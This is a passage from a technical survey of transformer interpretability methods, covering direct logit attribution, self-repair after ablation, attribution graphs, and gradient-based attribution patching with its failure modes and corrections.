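Raising the logit of 32 makes little sense if the head is predicting the next token. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the heads pass the start year to the feed-forward layers, which then compute which years come later. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output only along a chosen route. They took the replacement values from prompts whose start year ended in 01.

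Patching the direct route from layer 8's feed-forward part to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching the routes through later feed-forward parts lowered it by 39%. For layer 10, the figures were 56% and 16%. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct route, so it would rank layer 8 far too low.

### The scale depends on the whole sum

Freezing the normalisation makes the scores add up, but removing a component from the final sum would also change the divisor. In the two-token example with RMSNorm, the two calculations differ:

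| Component | Score with the divisor frozen | Direct effect with the divisor recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 1) | 0 | −0.26 |
| Block 1 (0, 2) | −0.63 | −0.78 |
| Block 2 (3, −1) | +1.26 | +1.53 |
| Sum | 0.63 | 0.48 |

The embedding favours neither city, so its score is 0, but it makes the final vector longer, which reduces Paris's lead from 0.89 to 0.63. The recomputed effects also do not add up to the actual lead, so no method can give both exact direct effects and an exact split in a model with normalisation.

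In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 with versions without LayerNorm to find out how large the discrepancy is in practice. They replaced the divisor with a fixed average, one normalisation layer at a time, and trained the model briefly after each step so that it could adapt. On held-out web text, GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of extra training. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the loss was 2.51 without LayerNorm and 2.48 with it.

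They then computed the frozen score and the recomputed direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. In the original model, the average difference between the two was 49% of the average direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). It was 58% in the copy with extra training and 0% in the model without LayerNorm, where the divisor is fixed and the two values must be equal. The 49% figure applies only to the logit of the correct token. Recomputing the divisor also rescales any offset that all the logits share. Softmax ignores this offset, so the error in a comparison between two tokens may be smaller.

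Some components act mainly through the divisor. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward part, which have large output weights but affect all logits almost equally. They lengthen the final vector, which makes the model less certain, as the embedding does in the toy example. A method that freezes the divisor cannot detect this effect. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, both in GPT-2 Medium and in a version of it without LayerNorm. The original model's loss rose, but the other version's loss did not change. The version without LayerNorm was also overconfident, which limits its use as a stand-in for the original. Attribution patching, a gradient method covered in a later section, became no more accurate without LayerNorm.

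Hanna and colleagues found less cause for concern in their own results. They compared the projected outputs of the most important neurons in layer 10 with direct effects from path patching, which keeps the normalisation in place. The neurons raised and lowered the same years under both methods, and only the magnitudes differed. This is compatible with the 49%, because a wrong divisor multiplies all of a component's scores by the same factor, which preserves their pattern across tokens, and because a single neuron changes the length of the final vector very little. The scores are therefore safer for finding which tokens a component favours than for comparing the sizes of different components' contributions.

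### Writing and erasing

Even with an exact divisor, a component can get a large score for a vector that another component has already cancelled. If block 2 in the toy example writes its −1 for Rome in response to block 1, then 1 of the 4 points in block 2's score only undoes half of block 1's −2.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model built for interpretability research. They followed the output $b$ of one attention head through the stream with the projection ratio

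$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which measures how much of $b$ the vector $a$ contains. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio between the stream and the head's output stayed close to 1 through layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention part of layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output.

To check that the six heads were reacting to the first one, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the vectors the six heads copy and left the rest of the stream unchanged. This stopped most of the erasure, and the ratio after layer 2 was 0.91.

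This cancellation is visible in the attribution scores. On 30 texts, Janiak and colleagues measured how much the early head and the erasing heads contributed to the logit gap between the model's two most likely next tokens. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on the early head. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average.

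They also wrote prompts to exploit the problem. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model rates "bottom" as more likely than "top", and direct logit attribution gives the early head substantial credit. But when they fed that head unrelated text, its score hardly changed. The head favours "bottom" over "top" regardless of the prompt, so it cannot be using the prompt to choose the answer. The scores of four other high-scoring heads changed greatly under the same test.

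Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which would expose a constant score of this kind. They also recommend activation patching. Their evidence comes from one head in a very small model, but McGrath and colleagues saw signs of erasure in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Its late feed-forward layers tended to lower the score of the model's top token, and lowered it less when the researchers ablated an attention layer that had raised it.

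### Compensation after an ablation

Ablating a component seems a natural way to check its score. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more to the answer.

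This effect, first called the Hydra effect, is now usually called self-repair. At middle layers, increased later attention and reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was closest, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the general explanation earlier researchers had suspected.

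Two simple mechanisms can produce this result. Let a component write $x$, which normally equals some input $u$, and let a later component add $f$, so that the output is $y = x + f$. McGrath and colleagues consider

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}.$$

In both cases, the first component has a direct effect of $u$, and setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output unchanged. With erasure, the output is always 0, so the first component makes no net contribution. With self-repair, the first component supplies the whole output until it is ablated, and then a backup takes over.

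Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether compensation also occurs on ordinary text. They ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens and defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, and so did heads in other model families. But it was rarely complete and varied widely between tokens, and on some tokens the logit rose after the ablation.

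Part of the compensation involves no reaction by later components at all. If the divisor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and only the final normalisation responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so $S/S'$ is above 1 and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

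Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where that head mattered most. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they substituted the head's output from other text, and on all of them when they substituted zeros. Across many layers, the change in the divisor made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regard this as a rough indication because the ratios are so noisy. They recommend freezing the normalisation during an ablation and avoiding zero ablation.

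A few neurons in the feed-forward layers accounted for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 such neurons per layer, the last-layer neuron that contributed most to repair made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head's effect and stopped when the head was removed. The neurons involved varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

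Self-repair does not affect every finding equally. *Successor Heads (2023)* examines attention heads that produce the next item in a sequence, such as Tuesday from Monday. In its breakdown of what a head does, this behaviour accounted for 33% by direct effect and 30% by total effect, while copying fell from 11% to 6%. Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers looking for the components involved in a task need only separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides them.

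### Backups or counterweights

The better measure depends on the mechanism. If a backup component switches on after the ablation, the ablation understates what the original component does in the intact model, and the direct effect is the better guide. If a later component was already cancelling part of the contribution before the ablation, the ablation gives the net contribution and the direct effect overstates it.

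Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for cancellation. They asked four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, they weakened the neurons' signal in steps. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves a neuron as it is, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. A component that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line,

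$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $E$ is the later component's contribution to the right answer and a negative $\gamma$ marks what they call a counterweight.

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution was −2.1 in the intact model, where it opposed the right answer, and became positive as the signal weakened and reversed. The slopes tended to be steeper where the first neuron's output weights lined up with the later component's input weights.

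Ahmad and colleagues tested only directions whose output weights promote or suppress words for true and false, so we can't infer from the 52 counterweights how common counterweights are. The straight-line relationship holds only within the signal's natural range. The change in the divisor explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than the roughly 30% for attention heads. But the two studies measured different quantities, and removing the signal of one or two neurons probably changes the length of the final vector less than removing a whole head does.

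Real backups may exist alongside counterweights. The classic examples of backups come from GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John that Li and Janson also used. Certain heads copy the name "John" to the output, and when researchers remove them, other heads copy it more. Ahmad and colleagues also tested this task and found that seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the straight line, all as counterweights.

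Rushing and Nanda suggest a different reason, based on the iterative-inference view of transformers. An early head that copies the name may also signal that the name has been copied, which stops later heads from copying it again. When Rushing and Nanda gave the later heads the stream vector that the early heads read, the later heads began copying too. However, the researchers noticed no self-repair for some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token.

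*When Bigger Becomes Brittle (2026)* reports both kinds of response in one model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information, one by one, the heads that suppress already predicted tokens almost stopped doing so, and the backup heads contributed more. The researchers then kept the retrieval heads and removed only their direct contribution to the later heads' inputs. The suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The backup heads must therefore respond to something else that changes after the ablation, perhaps in the components between them and the retrieval heads.

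Such backups are easy to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation (2026)* ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of removing each one alone. A randomly chosen head from the eight known backups outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the three main copying heads were removed raised this to 94%. Training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms (2025)* found that self-repair of one copying head grew steadily as GPT-2 Small trained further on the task, until it changed abruptly.

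### Attribution graphs

The same linear decomposition can explain intermediate steps as well as the output. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how parts of a model influence one another on a particular prompt.

Feed-forward parts are the first obstacle, because they are nonlinear and their neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward parts. It contains up to 30 million units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

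For a given prompt, the researchers then freeze every attention pattern, meaning the weights that determine which positions each head copies from, and every normalisation divisor. They also add error terms that make up the difference between the substitute and the original model. With these steps, the input to each feature becomes a plain sum:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, through skip connections and through the copying done by attention heads. Direct logit attribution applies this kind of sum once, at the output. An attribution graph applies it at every feature. Because each weight includes the routes through attention heads, it should already subtract what heads like those in GELU-4L erase by copying.

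On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, the model writes "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the right first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature for saying "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen. The graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why it moved.

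The error terms have no incoming connections, so whatever passes through them also stays unexplained. Without error terms and freezing, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model matched the original's top token on only 50% of prompts, after the researchers excluded easy prompts and those the original got wrong. Adding error terms and freezing makes the outputs match exactly by construction, so the match does not show that both models compute the answer in the same way.

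Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a tangent, which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The changes were mostly in the predicted direction. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have since replicated and extended the method and published their results on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website.

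### Splitting a block's output into paths

Direct logit attribution treats each block's output as one piece, although a later block may have built it from what earlier blocks wrote. If every block were linear, one could divide it further. With two blocks that multiply the stream by matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, an embedding $e$ and no normalisation, the logits are

$$W_U(I + A_2)(I + A_1)e = W_U(e + A_1e + A_2e + A_2A_1e).$$

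The last term is the path through both blocks. A network with $L$ blocks has $2^L$ such paths.

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends this to nonlinear blocks. A jet is a truncated Taylor series, which approximates a function near a chosen point from its value and derivatives there. When a block receives a sum of several vectors, the method expands the block around each vector separately and takes a weighted average of the expansions. Repeating this through the network gives one term for each path plus a remainder. The logit lens is the simplest case. It expands only the final normalisation and unembedding, around the stream vector at one layer, and uses no derivatives.

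The remainder can contain the most interesting part of the computation. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0, x - 3)$ and receives 2 from each of two earlier components outputs 1. But the function is constant at zero near $x = 2$, so both expansions give 0 no matter how many derivatives they include, and the entire output falls into the remainder. No split into separate contributions can represent this output, because the neuron responds only to the combination.

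Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more detailed expansion may not have a smaller remainder, and they describe their method as a way to rewrite the computation, not to approximate it. They can choose the weights to minimize the remainder, and in some of their experiments the expansion's logits pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's. The method also needs no text. For short paths, they can compute the result for every token in the vocabulary and list which word pairs a model has learned to continue.

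### Adding indirect effects to a feature's score

Many researchers label a feature by multiplying its output direction by $W_U$, which again captures only its direct effect. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add the effects that pass through later layers. If $v$ is the direction a feature writes at layer $l$, their score for the vocabulary is

$$s = W_U\Big[\prod_{k>l}(I + J^k)\Big]v,$$

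where $J^k$ holds the derivatives of the attention or feed-forward part $k$, and the product runs over all the later parts. The Jacobian lens averages the same kind of product over many texts, whereas Query Lens computes it on a reference input. A second version works backwards from the direction a feature reads, to find the input tokens that would activate it.

To test the labels, Lee and colleagues increased each feature's activation after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking. A method's output score is the share of these tokens that were in its top 25 list. For the input score, they took the tokens that activate the feature most strongly in real sentences and calculated the share that appear in the same list.

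| Model | Output score, direct effect only | Output score, Query Lens | Input score, direct effect only | Input score, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 21.7% |

Indirect effects matter most for features far from the end of the network being read, and Query Lens improves results most there. On the output side, the improvement is modest, and the method still misses about 85% or more of the tokens that a feature promotes. The test also changed the activations by more than the small amounts for which derivatives are reliable. Changing the activation and recording the logits, without using derivatives, did about as well on Gemma-3-270M and Qwen-3-1.7B at the best setting, but that setting differed between models.

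Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small set of directions. For every pair of layers in GPT-2 Small, they fitted a map from features to the later layer's responses, restricted to 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Maps into the same later layer overlapped much more than maps into different later layers. But they measured overlap between the directions in which a layer writes its response, which is only indirect evidence about the directions it reads.

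## Methods that need gradients, and steps that have none

Activation patching captures the indirect effects that direct logit attribution misses, but it takes a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per position because its effect can differ between positions. Gradients make it possible to estimate all of these total effects at once.

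### First-order effects from one backward pass

The researcher chooses a number $M$ that summarises the behaviour of interest, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A backward pass then applies the chain rule from $M$ back towards the input, which gives the derivative of $M$ with respect to every vector inside the model.

The simplest use of these derivatives is gradient times input, which scores each number $x_i$ in the input embeddings by

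$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $x'$ is a baseline that stands for missing information, and the original version sets it to zero. If $M$ is a linear function of the input, the scores are exact and add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

Attribution patching applies the same formula inside the model. Let $a$ be a component's vector on the clean prompt and $a'$ its vector on a corrupted one. Then

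$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a).$$

Activation patching measures the left side. Computing the right side takes two forward passes, to record $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a linear approximation to activation patching.

In the toy model where block 2 computes Paris from "the landmark is French", removing block 1's output (0, 2) lowers Paris's lead from 2 to 0. The gradient of the lead with respect to the stream after block 1 is (1, 1), so the estimated effect of replacing (0, 2) with (0, 0) is −2. This estimate is exact because the gradient includes block 2's response, which direct logit attribution leaves out, and that response is linear over the range of the change.

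### How skip connections shape the gradient

Multiplying out the chain-rule product behind the Jacobian lens, which has one factor $I + F'_k$ per block, splits the gradient into paths. For two blocks,

$$(I + F'_2)(I + F'_1) = I + F'_1 + F'_2 + F'_2F'_1.$$

These are the same paths as in the expansion of a linear network's output, but this split is exact for nonlinear blocks too, as long as each $F'_k$ comes from the actual run.

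Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured which paths carry the gradient in an image classifier with 54 blocks. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient along a path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks, and almost all of the total gradient came from paths with 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. For example, if every block shrank the gradient to a quarter of its size, paths through $k$ blocks would contribute in proportion to $\binom{54}{k}/4^k$, which is largest at $k = 10$ and $k = 11$.

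Veit and colleagues multiplied the number of paths by the typical size of the gradient on one path, which doesn't account for paths cancelling each other. A training experiment still supports their conclusion. They trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so that training mostly used short paths. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training. *On residual network depth* (2025) treats this work as the starting point for later mathematical accounts of residual networks as ensembles.

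Skip connections also make the gradient at one input more informative about the gradient at another. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) calculates the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs for networks of rectifier neurons, which output $\max(0, x)$. Without skip connections, the correlation falls as $1/2^L$ with the number of layers $L$. After 24 layers it is about 0.00000006, and a plot of the gradient against the input looks like white noise. With skip connections alone, the correlation falls as $(3/4)^L$. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input using statistics from many examples, slows the fall to about $1/\sqrt{L}$. Shrinking each block's output slows it further. In a 100-layer network, multiplying each block's output by 0.1 raises the predicted correlation from 0.1 to 0.7.

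Attribution patching extrapolates from the slope at a single point, so it would be useless if slopes were noise. The calculation by Balduzzi and colleagues covers only untrained networks with random weights, and they expect training to reduce the problem. They also did not study attention. Their result helps explain why linear estimates can work at all in deep residual models, but it does not show how accurate those estimates are in a trained transformer.

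### When the slope is zero but the effect is not

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-neuron example of how gradients mislead:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. Take $x = 2$ as the input and $x = 0$ as the baseline. The slope at 2 is 0, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 0, and attribution patching predicts that replacing 2 with 0 changes nothing, but the output drops from 1 to 0. In the other direction, the slope at 0 is 1, so the linear estimate for replacing 0 with 2 is a change of 2, twice the true change.

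Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the true change. The scores for all inputs always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, which took 20 to 300 gradient evaluations in their work.

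Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$. Shapley values, which come from game theory and average each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could be changed, assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

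The function $f$ has no derivative at $x = 1$, where its slope changes abruptly. This corner does not cause the error, because smoothing it would still leave the slope at $x = 2$ close to zero. Lundstrom (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, shows that integrated gradients for networks with such corners agree with those for smooth approximations of those networks.

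### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

In a transformer, the softmax inside attention often produces flat regions. If only one key vector changes, the attention weight on that position follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the position's score relative to the others. At $s = 8$ the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.0003. If a patch lowers $s$ to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the linear estimate is a fall of 0.003.

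Attribution patching missed some important components in Pythia-12B, and Kramár and colleagues found that many of these were keys and queries whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. Their fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. For all keys and queries together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

They also fixed a second failure, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 2% reduces the estimated total to 0.002, so a component with a real effect drops out of the ranking. The fix blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the scores, and averages their absolute values. This breaks up the cancellation but needs one backward pass per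 layer.

Kramár and colleagues found that the combined method, AtP\*, identified the most important components of Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters using less compute than the alternatives they tried. For attention, the softmax repair accounted for most of the improvement. The cancellation repair helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because different effects cancel on different prompts. They assessed only how well the method ranks components, and assumed that researchers would check the top-ranked ones by activation patching. That check removes false positives but misses any important component that the estimate ranked too low to be checked.

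The sizes of the estimates can be far off even when their ranking is useful. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects, and the measured effects were on average about half as large as estimated. For the outliers the paper examined, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the patch grew stronger. The toy function does the same starting from $x = 0$.

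### Averaging the gradient over a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching, which scores connections, called edges, instead of components. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its heads, feed-forward parts, input and output. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{v} L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big),$$

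where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the input embeddings, $L$ is a loss and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. Because the method blends the input embeddings, and not each component's output separately, the same $m$ passes serve every edge. Five were enough.

The averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence from the model's normal output as the loss. On the clean prompt, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and plain attribution patching would score every edge as irrelevant.

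Hanna and colleagues used the scores to select small circuits, subsets of edges that should reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. They then corrupted all the other edges and measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit performs as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts.

Averaging the gradient raised faithfulness by at least 0.2 at every circuit size when the task was to name the country for a capital city. Circuits chosen with the single gradient were completely unfaithful on subject-verb agreement until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer was scored too low. On the sentences about Mary and John, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while activation patching exceeded 0.8 when it used the difference in logits as its metric.

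Averaging did not consistently reduce the error in the individual scores. It helped mainly by improving the ranking of the few dozen most important edges. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which proposes a method based on the spectrum of the gradients, notes that circuits are usually judged by KL divergence. Using KL divergence for the scores therefore optimises the same quantity that the test measures, so a good result on that test is weaker evidence that the circuit is right.

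### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) needs two forward passes and one backward pass, as attribution patching does, but replaces the gradient. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) treat the normalisation divisor as a constant and change how the backward pass handles nonlinear functions. GELU, a common activation function, computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed, so it replaces the local slope with the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point. For a patch that sets the neuron's input to zero, this slope gives the exact change in the neuron's output.

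The test used 100 pairs of sentences like those about Mary and John. The table gives the correlation with activation patching scores, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
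| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP was better almost everywhere, but its correlations were far lower on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, than on the others. These results come from using the rules together, so it is also unclear which rule produced the gains. Nanda suggested that normalisation makes attribution patching fail on the residual stream, but Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 did not make attribution patching more accurate.

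Sundararajan and colleagues object to modified backward passes of this kind because two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. This matters more for explaining which inputs affected an output than for studying a particular network's components, since the latter is about the implementation itself. A more practical problem is that RelP misses GPT-2's confidence neurons, as does direct logit attribution with a frozen divisor.

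### Correcting the estimate afterwards

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $M$,

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

One can calculate the second term without building $H$. This takes about three times as much compute per component as a backward pass. A researcher can also compare the term's size with that of the first term to identify estimates that are likely to be unreliable, and correct only those.

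For feed-forward neurons, Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature behind this error, and a correction based on it gave errors above 750%. This is consistent with Kramár and colleagues' softmax repair, because keys and queries feed directly into the softmax, while a neuron's output must still pass through the rest of the network.

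For $f(x)$ at $x = 2$, the second derivative is also zero, so the extra term adds nothing. Zhang and Wang handle large changes by splitting the patch into steps and computing both terms at each step, which would reveal the slope below $x = 1$. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They estimate that computing integrated gradients separately for each component at that scale would take about 25 days per task on one GPU.

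A third approach measures some of the errors directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of components, takes the median error, and shifts all the other estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch the components with the largest estimates.

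Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned from a few earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of attention heads' average effect on factual completions by 75% to 79%. The researchers project that, within a few thousand prompts, the correction saves more computation than learning it takes. The correction requires similar errors across prompts but not a smooth function, so it might also help with the discrete steps below.

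### Steps that jump

In the steps discussed so far, the derivative existed almost everywhere but was sometimes misleading. Other steps make a discrete choice. A small change either leaves the choice the same, so the derivative through it is zero, or flips the choice, so the output jumps.

Suppose a router picks whichever of two experts has the higher score. Expert 1 has score $x$ and always writes 5, and expert 2 has score $1 - x$ and always writes 1. At $x = 0.6$ the output is 5. Changing $x$ to 0.3 selects expert 2, and the output falls by 4. The gradient at 0.6 is zero, as in the saturation example. But here it is also zero everywhere else except at the jump, so integrated gradients returns zero too. Completeness fails because the output is not a continuous function of $x$, which Sundararajan and colleagues' proof requires.

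Software for computing gradients gives no warning when this happens. It differentiates everything around the choice and treats the choice as given.

| Step | What the gradient holds fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert selection | Which experts run | What other experts would have written |
| Top-k sparse attention | Which earlier positions the model reads | Content at positions it would have read instead |
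| Sampled reasoning text | Every word already written | Effects of writing something else |
| Tool call or retrieval | The text that came back | Effects of a different query or result |

### Expert selection and surrogate gradients

A mixture-of-experts block usually runs several experts and adds up their outputs with weights that come from the router's scores:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

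The gradient passes through the weights $g_i$ and the experts $E_i$, but not through the set $S$. When a block selects four experts, the fourth and fifth have equal scores at the moment they switch places. The new expert takes over the old one's weight, so the output jumps by that weight times the difference between their outputs. If the fourth expert has a weight of 0.05, a single switch may hardly matter, but a patch in an early layer can cause switches in many later layers.

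Activation patching includes these switches between experts because it reruns the router. A researcher who uses gradients can at least compare which experts the router selects on the clean and corrupted prompts, then patch the components before any layer where the selected experts differ. The same caution applies to the Jacobian lens, whose derivatives also hold the selected experts fixed.

Engineers face a related problem in training, where a choice with zero gradient gives the weights behind it no signal. A common solution is a straight-through estimate, which makes the hard choice in the forward pass but uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in in the backward pass. In the two-expert example, the stand-in could be a blend of the two outputs, with expert 1's share given by

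$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2x-1)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ determines how sharply the blend switches. The true change from $x = 0.6$ to 0.3 is −4. The straight-through estimate is −0.6 at $\tau = 1$, −2.5 at $\tau = 0.1$, and practically zero at $\tau = 0.01$, because the blend has become almost as flat as the real choice. A training signal only has to point in a useful direction, but an attribution score is supposed to have the right size, and here the size depends on $\tau$, which is not part of the model. The estimate also requires the output of the expert that did not run.

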